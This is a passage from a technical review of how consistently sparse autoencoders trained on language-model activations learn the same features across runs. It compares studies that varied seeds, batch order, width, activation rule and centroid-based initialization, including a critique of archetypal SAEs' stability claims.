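Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, which Pythia was also trained on. Each step used 32 whole sequences of 2,049 tokens, or 65,568 activations, so tokens from the same sequence stayed together. With the illustrative correlation of 0.1 used earlier, each batch is as informative as about 320 independent activations.

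Two runs shared 42% of their latents under the team's strict test, which covers both encoder and decoder vectors. The matched pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups. Average similarity was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings gave a latent the same partner, and 0.33 when they gave it different ones. Sparse autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B shared only 30%.

Seven more runs on Pythia brought the total to nine. About 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, compared with 58% when searching only one other SAE. A curve that levels off above zero fit the decline much better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched no matter how many runs were added.

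An unmatched latent can still have a clear meaning. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short fragments inside longer words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

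### What a fixed order hides

If batch order also affects which features an SAE learns, this design can't detect it. For a single feature, let $p(o)$ be the probability, over random starting weights, that a run with batch order $o$ learns it. Two runs that share the order $o$ both learn the feature with probability $p(o)^2$, which averages to $\mathbb{E}[p(o)^2]$ over all orders. If each run has its own order, the probability is $(\mathbb{E}[p(o)])^2$. The difference is

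$$\mathbb{E}[p(o)^2] - (\mathbb{E}[p(o)])^2 = \operatorname{Var}[p(o)],$$

which is never negative. On average, then, sharing the order makes runs agree more, unless order has no effect at all.

Suppose an SAE learns a feature 90% of the time under half of all orders and 50% of the time under the other half. Two runs will both learn it 53% of the time if they share an order and 49% of the time if they don't. A team that uses a single order will measure either 90% or 50%, however many runs it trains, and can't tell from its data that other orders would give a different value.

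The 42% agreement was therefore measured with a single batch order. It would probably be the same or lower if each run had its own order, although any single order can give unusually high or low agreement.

### A much higher figure from another study

Song and colleagues argue, more optimistically, that with the right design, SAEs can be highly consistent. Their TopK SAEs had an average matched similarity of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. Brzozowski and Chung read the code and found that this study also fixed the batch order, so batch order does not explain the difference from the 42% figure.

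The results differ partly because 0.82 is an average cosine similarity, while 42% is a share of latents. One comparison of two TopK SAEs on Pythia allows a rough conversion. In it, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs (83%) had a similarity above 0.58. If the average there was also 0.82, then between 54% and 83% of the latents had a match above 0.7. Even the lower bound exceeds 42%, but this estimate ignores the encoder vectors.

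The SAEs also differed in almost every other respect. Song and colleagues used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, trained on the residual stream after layer 8 and stopped at 500 million tokens. For each type of SAE, they tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest consistency. They drew their batches from a shuffle buffer, whereas Paulo and Belrose used whole sequences. Better mixing might explain some of the higher agreement, but the other differences make it impossible to isolate its effect.

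Agreement depended strongly on how often a latent was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues explain this by competition for space in the dictionary. They built synthetic data from 800 known features in ten groups, with the second group half as common as the first, the third one-third as common, and so on. In an SAE with only 80 latents, the number of latents per group was proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 latents and the rarest fewer than two, although each group contains 80 features. With so few latents for a rare group, separate runs can easily learn different features from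 it.

Runs also disagree when an SAE has more latents than there are true features. An SAE with 160 latents for 80 true features recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed only at 0.77. Several latents were good matches for the same true feature, and the runs ended up with different ones. A real SAE can have both problems at once, with spare latents for common subjects and too few for rare ones.

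Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship between how often a latent is active and whether it recurs across SAEs. The most active latents usually had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the least active usually had none. But many latents without counterparts were active more often than the average latent that recurred in all eight, so rarity is only one source of disagreement between the SAEs.

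### Ninety-six runs and a rate for every latent

With only two runs, a latent either has a match or doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, which let them estimate how often each latent recurs. For latent $i$ of a chosen SAE, numbered 0, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(r)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\}, \qquad N = 95.$$

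The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if run $r$ contains a decoder vector close enough to $d_i^{(0)}$ and 0 otherwise. With 95 other SAEs, the cutoffs mean that a latent is unstable if at most 4 of them contain a match and stable if at least 91 do.

The large number of runs makes it easier to identify latents that recur rarely. A latent with a 10% chance of appearing in any given SAE has a 43% chance of being absent from eight other SAEs, so the 35% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine runs must include some that recur occasionally. Among 95 other SAEs, the same latent would have about nine or ten matches.

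The mean of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents was about 0.75, so on average about three quarters of one SAE's latents had a match in another, judging by decoder vectors alone. Most latents had rates near 1 or 0, with 52% stable and 10% unstable.

At each step, the trainer drew 8,192 activations at random from a store of 262,144, so the batches were reasonably mixed. The shared sampling seed made these draws the same in every run.

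#### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They mostly responded to surface patterns in the text, such as words beginning with "Tro" or containing "wr". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically written descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. From the descriptions alone, GPT-5 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy.

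To measure the latents' importance, the team switched off random sets of stable and unstable ones, using four times as many unstable latents because they are active less often. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced explained variance and made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones did considerably more harm.

This suggests how Conmy's unshuffled SAEs could have learned different features and still scored well. If removing the shuffle mainly replaced latents of this kind with equally useful ones, L0 and loss recovered would hardly change.

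#### A control with a random language model

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer latents were stable, and most were unstable. If these runs also shared their batches, as the description of the procedure implies, then identical batches are not enough to make SAEs agree, and most of the agreement on the trained model must come from structure in its activations. A shared order could still add to the agreement where such structure exists.

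### The same plane with different axes

An unstable latent may be one of several equally good ways to describe the same part of the activation space, as in the earlier example of three latents on a circle. Two SAEs can differ in this way even if both reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose a group of activations lies in a plane, at angles between 20 and 70 degrees, and each SAE describes them with two latents.

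| | First decoder vector | Second decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 20° | 70° |
| SAE B | −30° | 120° |

The vectors of A and B span the same plane, and every activation in the group lies between the two vectors of A and also between the two vectors of B, so both SAEs can reconstruct it exactly as a sum of their two vectors with non-negative weights. But each vector of A is 50 degrees from the nearest vector of B, a cosine of 0.64, so the two SAEs share no latents at the usual threshold. A TopK loss with $k = 2$ favours neither, so the outcome depends on the initialization and the direction of the early updates.

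The synthetic data with a crowded plane, described earlier, behaved this way. Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that the true directions in the plane could be partly recovered using the SAE's reconstruction error. They took examples in which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the error back to that latent's contribution, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's own latents were, so the data contained information about those directions even though the SAE had learned other axes. The method requires knowing the number of true directions, so it is a diagnostic for synthetic data rather than a training method.

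For GPT-2, they tested whether the unstable latents of different runs occupy the same region. The main directions of the unstable decoder vectors in one SAE also described the unstable vectors of the other SAEs well. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one SAE worked about equally well on another.

The region has far more dimensions than a plane, however. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, was between 450 and 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. The unstable latents are reproducibly somewhat concentrated, but they still use most of the available dimensions.

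Another result suggests that training favours some of these unstable directions. The team pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those with the highest reappearance rates. After about 2 million tokens of further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was much more stable. But even in that short time, some of its latents had moved to directions with lower reappearance rates, presumably because those directions were useful for reconstruction.

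### The disagreement about ReLU and TopK

The studies contradict each other on which type of SAE is more stable. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. They suggest that TopK reduces overlap because its output jumps whenever a latent enters or leaves the top $k$, which may create more local optima. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with an average similarity of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 and 0.57 on Gemma 2 2B.

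Gerasimov and colleagues side with the first result. Their comparison on GPT-2 also gives the explained variance (EV), which helps to separate stability from the quality of the reconstruction:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | EV | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
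| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

The ReLU SAEs reconstruct less well than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, which the team describes as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But this trade-off doesn't explain the whole gap in stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 have almost the same explained variance, yet the TopK SAE has about nine times as many unstable latents.

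The example with the plane suggests a reason. SAE B can rebuild every activation, but its vectors are so far apart that they partly cancel, and the sum of its two coefficients is 3.5 times that of SAE A. An L1 penalty would therefore favour A, while TopK limits only the number of active latents, which is the same for both. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest more generally that a penalty reduces the number of nearly equivalent solutions.

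Song and colleagues report that many latents in their ReLU SAEs were almost never active and pulled down the average score. A latent that hardly trains stays close to its random starting direction, which differs from run to run. Few latents in the GPT-2 comparison can have been in that condition, because the share of unstable latents there was very low. The disagreement may therefore have more to do with how many latents stayed alive than with the activation rule, though nobody has tested this. Song and colleagues also cite the 30% overlap on Llama as a result for standard ReLU SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs, and this error makes the studies' results seem to conflict more than they do.

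BatchTopK was as stable as TopK on GPT-2, but every run used identical batches, so the test could not have detected BatchTopK's sensitivity to batch composition.

### Number of active latents, training length and width

#### More active latents

A larger $k$ lowered agreement in both studies that varied it with other settings fixed. On GPT-2, the unstable share rose from 5.3% at $k = 32$ to 11.8% at $k = 80$, although reconstruction improved. This fits the idea of equivalent axes, since a token with more active latents can be reconstructed in more ways. On Pythia, Song and colleagues' most consistent TopK SAE had $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried, but on Gemma it had $k = 80$.

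A very small $k$ can also harm feature recovery. On synthetic data in which every example combined eight features, SAEs recovered the true directions best at $k = 8$. Recovery dropped sharply at smaller $k$ and declined only slowly at larger $k$. An SAE with too few active latents has to merge features or ignore some.

#### Longer training

Paulo and Belrose report that overlap grows with longer training, which is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that more training does not remove instability. In runs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens on GPT-2, the unstable share fell early on and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept growing by smaller and smaller amounts. Increasing training from 1 billion tokens, the main setting, to 10 billion therefore removed only a small part of the remaining instability.

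Average similarity was also still rising for some SAE types when Song and colleagues stopped training at 500 million tokens, so comparisons between short runs will tend to exaggerate how much two SAEs would differ after longer training.

None of these results shows why longer training makes the runs agree more. Each run may get closer to a good solution by itself, or the same additional batches may push them all in the same direction. If each run had its own batch order, only the first effect would remain.

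#### Wider dictionaries

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows. Gerasimov and colleagues tested three widths in nine places and got a mixed picture:

| Model and layer | Unstable at 16,384 latents | At 32,768 | At 65,536 | Stable at 16,384 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
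| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

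In each model, the widest dictionary had fewer unstable latents than the narrowest at the earliest layer but more at the latest layer. The stable share fell with width in seven of the nine places, which is closer to Paulo and Belrose's result. Small differences probably mean little, since the figures for GPT-2 at layer 7 are 8.0% and 44.7% here but 9.8% and 52.2% in the comparison of SAE types.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested whether the latents of a small SAE reappear in larger ones in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the decoder vectors in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of five larger SAEs, the largest 32 times as wide. So a wider SAE can keep most of the features of a narrow one, even if the latents it adds are less reproducible.

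Their explanation is a theorem about which features an SAE must find. Suppose every activation is an exact combination of a few features from a fixed list, and feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, with the most common features first. Under some regularity conditions, a dictionary of size $m$ with suitable sparsity recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

where $M$ is the total number of features and $C$ is a constant. In words, a feature is safe if it is common compared with all the features for which the dictionary has no room.

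Peng and colleagues do not discuss what the theorem implies for training order. It covers every dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, however the dictionary was trained. If the assumptions hold, a well-trained SAE will therefore contain the most common features whatever its starting weights and batch order, but the theorem does not guarantee this for rarer features. The guaranteed set may also be small, and real activations may not be exact combinations of fixed features.

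The same paper compared SAEs trained on different collections of text and found that the SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their decoder vectors. Replacing the texts is a much bigger change than reordering them, so reordering alone would probably leave at least that much in common in the same setting. However, each text gives only one vector, so the training data lacks the clusters of similar activations that make shuffling necessary when training SAEs on language model activations.

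In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) varied the seed but kept the batches the same. They trained five TopK SAEs at each of two widths, 3,072 and 6,144 latents, on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a small model of children's stories. Their method compares when latents are active and weights each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation. It then assigns the energy of one SAE's latents to those of the other so that the energy-weighted difference between their activation patterns is as small as possible.

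In all three models and at both widths, weak latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the disagreement. The lowest-energy latents together held about 10% of the total energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement. The strongest latents held about half of the energy and accounted for only 16% to 29%. This agrees with the masking experiment on GPT-2, since latents with little energy also contribute little to the reconstruction.

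A toy experiment in the same paper shows that the percentages reported in this field can depend heavily on how latents are matched. For SAEs with 64 latents on a very small language model, 1% of latents had a match above 0.7 by decoder vector, but about 30% had one by activation pattern. Two runs can therefore learn latents that activate on the same tokens but have different decoder vectors.

### Which latents a change of order could reach

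If a new initialization can replace a latent, a new batch order might do so too, because both affect the path the weights take through the same loss. Latents in a shared subspace are the clearest candidates. When two sets of axes reconstruct equally well, the loss doesn't pull the weights from one set to the other, so a small difference in the early batches could determine which set the autoencoder learns. Two perfect shuffles with different random draws might produce such a change just as well as a good shuffle and a poor one.

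Another reason rare latents might be sensitive to batch order is that they have few chances to learn. In Song and colleagues' study, each latent in the rarest group was active between about 50 and 1,200 times over all of training. For a latent near the bottom of that range, it could matter a great deal whether those activations come early, late or all at once. But the group contains only 127 latents, less than 1% of the dictionary.

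The unstable latents on GPT-2 are not rare in this sense, since an average one is active on 0.18% of tokens, or about 15 times per batch of 8,192 activations. Most of them also respond to word fragments, which are scattered over many texts. The features most at risk from a poor shuffle are concentrated in a few texts, like the rare language in the earlier calculation. None of these studies sorted latents by how tightly their activations cluster, so it is unknown how stable the latents for such concentrated features are.

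Two studies of Pythia-160M at a width of 32,768 mixed their training data differently, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of shuffling. In the first, which put whole sequences in each batch, 35% of latents had no counterpart in eight other runs. In the second, which drew batches from a store, only 9.6% were unstable at layer 7. One would expect a difference in this direction if poor mixing made features less reproducible. But the first study used the output of a feed-forward block, while the second used the residual stream. The first also required the encoder vectors to match, and its eight comparisons can't distinguish a latent that recurs in a tenth of all runs from one that never does. Any of these could produce much of the gap. A fair test would train both sets of SAEs on the same activations and change only the mixing.

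## Archetypal SAEs and the separation of initialization from batch order

The seed studies described so far changed the starting weights and kept the batches the same. A dispute over a method called the archetypal SAE involves runs that share their starting dictionary but differ in other ways. These runs come closer than any other published work to isolating batch order, but the evidence is indirect because their starting weights may not all have been the same.

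### Decoder vectors built from data

In an ordinary SAE, a decoder vector can point in any direction. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie each one to the data. They sort the activations into clusters with the k-means algorithm and take the mean of each cluster, its centroid. Each decoder vector is a weighted average of these centroids $c_1, \dots, c_r$ plus a small correction $\Lambda_i$:

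$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{r} w_{ij}\,c_j + \Lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{r} w_{ij} = 1, \qquad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert_2 \le \delta.$$

The possible weighted averages make up the convex hull of the centroids, the smallest convex shape containing them all. In the strict version, $\delta = 0$, so every decoder vector stays inside the hull. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each vector lie up to $\delta$ outside the hull. Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$, the corrections and the encoder, while the centroids stay fixed. The method changes only the decoder, so it works with TopK or any other activation rule.

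In the published pseudocode, $w_{ii}$ starts at 1 and all other weights and all corrections start at 0, so $d_i$ starts at $c_i$. Two runs with the same centroids therefore begin with the same dictionary, whatever their seeds.

Fel and colleagues tested the method on image models. For DINOv2, a Meta model that computes an activation for each image patch, they trained on about 250 million patches per epoch for up to 50 epochs, with 32,000 centroids. They trained each kind of dictionary four times with different seeds and measured stability as the average cosine similarity after Hungarian matching. The table shows their results for dictionaries of 2,000 vectors. Convex NMF is an older dictionary-learning method that also builds its vectors from data points.

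| Method | Stability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| RA-SAE with TopK | 0.927 | 89.3% |

RA-SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and was almost as stable as the older method. Among the ordinary SAEs, ReLU was more stable than TopK, as it was in the comparisons on GPT-2.

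Fel and colleagues attribute the gain in stability to the hull, and support this with a theorem. For two archetypal dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ of $M$ vectors, built from the same data matrix $A$ without corrections, it reduces to

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \le 2\sqrt{M}\,\lVert A \rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. But this holds for any two dictionaries in the hull. No vector in the hull is longer than the longest data point, so neither dictionary can have a norm above $\sqrt{M}\,\lVert A \rVert_F$, and adding the two norms gives the bound. Two dictionaries at opposite ends of the data satisfy it just as two identical ones do. The theorem shows that the decoder vectors can't wander far from the data, which is weaker than showing that separate runs agree.

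They also offer an explanation for the instability of ordinary SAEs. If the rows of $Z$ hold the latents' activations on each example, the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the dictionary is

$$2\,(Z^{\top}Z D - Z^{\top}A).$$

The part with $A$ pulls the decoder vectors towards the data. The other part contains the current dictionary, and they argue that the random start keeps its influence through this part. This can't be the whole mechanism, because if $Z$ stayed fixed and $Z^{\top}Z$ were invertible, the error would have a single minimum, and enough training would erase the influence of the start. The start can have a lasting effect because the early weights determine which latents are active on which examples, and so which examples each latent learns from. Early batches could have a lasting effect in the same way.

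### Which randomness each study varied

Brzozowski and Chung classify the main stability studies by which sources of randomness they varied. By their account, the archetypal runs fixed the initialization and varied the batch order, the reverse of the seed studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Song and colleagues. The ordinary SAEs in the same comparison started from random dictionaries, so the archetypal ones had an advantage before training began.

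They note in a footnote to their table that the encoder weights of the archetypal SAEs did vary from seed to seed. They still count the initialization as fixed, because the stability score compares only decoder vectors, and encoder weights can influence those only through the gradients. That is reasonable for their argument about the score, but the variation in encoder weights matters a good deal for the question of batch order, since the encoder determines which latents are active in the first batches.

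Their entry for batch order is also less certain than it looks. Fel and colleagues state only that they changed the random seed and kept the dataset the same. An example in the documentation for Overcomplete, the Kempner Institute's software library that accompanies the method, creates a PyTorch data loader without turning on shuffling. The loader then reads the data in stored order, so every run would use the same batches in the same order in every epoch. If a user stored DINOv2 activations image by image, with 196 patches per image, each batch of 1,024 would contain patches from only about five images. The code used to produce the published scores may differ from this example.

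Some studies varied the initial weights, the training texts and their order together. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* is an early example, because its seed check changed the texts along with the seed. Besides comparing features, Braun and colleagues plotted L0 and the damage to the model's predictions for SAEs trained with two seeds at three layers of GPT-2. Both measures hardly changed with the seed, even for the SAEs trained only on the KL divergence, whose features did change. That change could have come from the initial weights, the texts or their order.

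*SALVE* (2025), a paper on editing neural networks through SAE latents, has the same limitation. Its ten autoencoders differed in seed, starting weights and data shuffling, and each learned a distinct set of latents. When these latents were used to suppress individual classes, the same classes were hardest to suppress in all ten cases.

The table summarizes the designs. "Varied" in the last column means the runs saw different batches because the order or the data changed.

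| Study | Starting decoder | Starting encoder | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Varied | Varied | Same |
| Song and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Same |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Same |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal | Same | Varied | Varied, according to the audit |
| *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* | Varied | Varied | Varied, with different texts |
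| *SALVE* | Varied | Varied | Varied |

None of these studies kept both the encoder and the decoder the same while changing the batches.

### Ending alike and growing alike

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs end training with similar dictionaries, from stabilization, where the dictionaries start out different and become similar during training. Two runs that start with the same dictionary can be stable because neither moves far from it, so stabilization is better evidence that the data determines the features.

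To tell them apart, Brzozowski and Chung measured the distance between the dictionaries of paired SAEs every 100 steps throughout training. Each SAE had 4,096 latents with $k = 20$ and was trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M after layer 6, using 50 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 24,400 steps. They defined the distance as one minus the cosine similarity of each decoder vector to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, averaged over all latents.

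- Two ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts began far apart and ended at a distance of about 0.17.
- Two archetypal SAEs with the usual shared start stayed at about zero throughout.
- Two archetypal SAEs with random weights $w_{ij}$ and corrections began at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.35.

The third pair of SAEs has the hull constraint but not the shared initialization. The two SAEs grew more alike, but more slowly than the ordinary ones, so the constraint gave no advantage in this setting.

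The comparison doesn't rule out an advantage in other settings. Brzozowski and Chung used as many centroids as latents, whereas Fel and colleagues used 32,000 centroids for 2,000 latents in their main comparison. Having fewer centroids to combine may have made the hull more restrictive. The run was also short, at fifty million tokens, a tenth of what Song and colleagues used. Both distances might have kept falling with longer training. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that they tried no other hyperparameters and that longer training could change the ranking.

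If the two runs of a pair trained on the same batches, that could explain part of a falling distance, just as it could explain part of the gains from longer training. Brzozowski and Chung recommend watching the whole trajectory, but only runs with different batch orders would rule out that explanation.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a fairer test of data-derived initialization for the SAEs they built from recurring latents. These SAEs also started from chosen directions, but the reappearance rates came from comparing them with SAEs that started from random weights. A shared starting dictionary therefore can't explain the agreement, though the original runs all used the same batch order.

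### An ordinary SAE started from the centroids

If the shared initialization explains the stability of archetypal SAEs, an ordinary SAE with the same initialization should be just as stable. Brzozowski and Chung tested this on Fel and colleagues' published example, which uses DINOv2 activations from rabbit pictures, and on Pythia-160M activations from Wikipedia text. They trained for 20 epochs and compared two runs in each condition. They measured distance using Hungarian matching, so the values are not directly comparable with those from the 50-million-token runs.

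| Condition | Distance, vision | Explained variance, vision | Distance, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAEs with shared centroids reconstructed better than the archetypal ones and also agreed more closely, so the hull is not necessary for high stability. The ordinary SAEs' average cosine on the vision data was 0.932, almost the same as the 0.927 that Fel and colleagues reported for RA-SAE, although the datasets and settings differed.

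Brzozowski and Chung also ran an archetypal SAE with the hull constraint switched off. They froze the weights $w_{ij}$ and let the decoder vectors move freely from the centroids. The results matched the last row of the table to every reported digit. They point out that this adds no independent support, because the two programs carry out the same computation.

Brzozowski and Chung also object that uncentred activations may have inflated the original scores. On DINOv2, the average cosine between centroids was 0.298 before they subtracted the mean and about zero afterwards, the same pattern they found on Pythia. Fel and colleagues describe standardizing every coordinate, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published notebook or the library. They centred the data in their own experiments, so the effect doesn't affect the distances in the table.

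None of this affects the other advantages that Fel and colleagues report. For example, they tested whether SAEs gave each object its own latent, using pictures assembled from known objects. The strict archetypal version identified the objects with 95% to 96% accuracy, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK and about 77% for the k-means centroids alone. Brzozowski and Chung dispute only the claim about stability, and Fel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

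### What still differed between runs with a shared start

The two ordinary SAEs in the last row began with identical decoders and ended 0.068 or 0.112 apart, so something other than the decoders' initialization must have separated them. If the only cause was the batch order, these figures would directly measure how much the order changes a dictionary.

Hardware noise is an unlikely cause because it would have affected the two equivalent programs differently, and their results agreed exactly. That leaves the encoder weights, the batch order, or both.

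Brzozowski and Chung write that they fixed PyTorch's random seed before each training run so that differences between conditions would come from initialization "rather than encoder weight randomness". They don't say whether the two runs of a pair used the same seed. The seed's effect also depends on whether the program sets it before or after drawing the encoder weights, and on whether the data loader shuffles.

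| Possible arrangement | Encoder weights | Batch order | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed controls weights and batches | Same | Same | Zero |
| Same seed controls weights, batches shuffled separately | Same | Different | Above zero |
| Program draws weights first, then sets the same seed | Different | Same | Above zero |
| Each run has its own seed, loader does not shuffle | Different | Same | Above zero |
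| Each run has its own seed, loader shuffles | Different | Different | Above zero |

The measured distances rule out only the first row. The second row best fits the stated purpose of fixing the seed. Brzozowski and Chung also suggest that starting from centroids makes training less sensitive to "the stochastic batch order", which implies that the order differed, as in the second or last row. But the library's example uses an unshuffled loader, so the fourth row is also possible, and their description isn't detailed enough to determine which row applies.

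The trajectories add to the uncertainty. The archetypal pair with a shared start stayed near zero distance for 50 million tokens, while the same kind of pair in the ablations moved 0.170 apart on Pythia. The choice of metric could explain some of this gap, since the nearest-neighbour distance is never larger than the Hungarian one, and so could the differences in data and training length. But the near-zero distance could also mean that the two archetypal runs were trained almost identically, despite being labelled as different.

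### Whether batch order matters less than initialization

In the table, the distance on the vision data fell from 0.433 to 0.068 once the runs shared a starting decoder. This is evidence that batch order has a small effect compared with initialization only if the runs used different batch orders, and they may have used the same one. In that case, 0.068 measures the effect of the encoder weights.

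Even if the order did differ, many features could have changed at a distance of 0.068. A latent without a match at the 0.7 threshold contributes more than 0.3 to the average, so at most 23% of latents can be unmatched. For Pythia, with a distance of 0.112, the limit is 37%. The actual shares could be far lower, but Brzozowski and Chung report only the averages, which aren't enough to determine them.

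A latent that starts at a centroid, the mean of a group of similar activations, already points towards a dense part of the data. A random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most of what the latent will have to represent, and the early batches may determine which group of activations it comes to represent. Batch order could therefore matter much more from a random start than from a centroid.

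The earlier problem with one weight and two equal minima shows how such a comparison can mislead. Two runs that both start at 0.8 end on the same side whatever their order, while two that start at random points between $-1$ and 1 do so only half the time. Order decides the outcome for runs that start at 0, but someone who compared only the first two cases would miss this and conclude that only the start matters. Initializing an SAE from centroids may be like starting at 0.8, while initializing it randomly may be like starting at 0.

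Some evidence suggests that the effects of a good or bad initialization can outlast a short period of training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs initialized from pooled latents that rarely recurred still explained much less variance after brief tuning than those initialized from the most common latents. SAEs initialized from a random sample of the pool were in between. The tuning was much shorter than a normal training run, so the result doesn't show how long such differences would last.

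The comparison also depends on the length of training. Runs with a shared initial dictionary start at distance zero and can only move apart, while runs with random starts begin far apart and, in the Pythia experiment, moved closer together. After a single step, the runs with a shared dictionary would look far more alike than those with random starts, even if batch order and initialization had equally large effects in the long run. The two distances might approach each other with more training, but the ablations give only the final values, so they don't show whether this had begun.

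Two missing comparisons would help. The first is between ordinary SAEs that start with the same random encoder and decoder weights but are trained with different batch orders. This would measure the effect of order from the kind of initialization most projects use. The second is between SAEs trained on the same batches but initialized from different sets of centroids, for instance from k-means runs with different seeds. This would show how much of the agreement comes from sharing one set of centroids rather than from starting near dense data. No published SAE study seems to have made the first comparison.

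## Random against diversity-based sampling from the activation stream

Two training runs can differ in the order of their activations or in which activations they use. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of using different activations in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on only part of an activation stream, chose that part in two ways, and matched some of the resulting latents with those of an SAE trained on the whole stream. No two of their runs used the same activations in a different order, so their evidence on order is indirect.

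### Keeping 1% of every buffer

Ghosh and colleagues streamed web text through Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B and trained four types of SAE on one layer of each. Each time the buffer refilled, they kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the new activations, for total budgets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million. The largest run served as the reference. The table shows the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test against that reference when activations were kept at random.

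| Model and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
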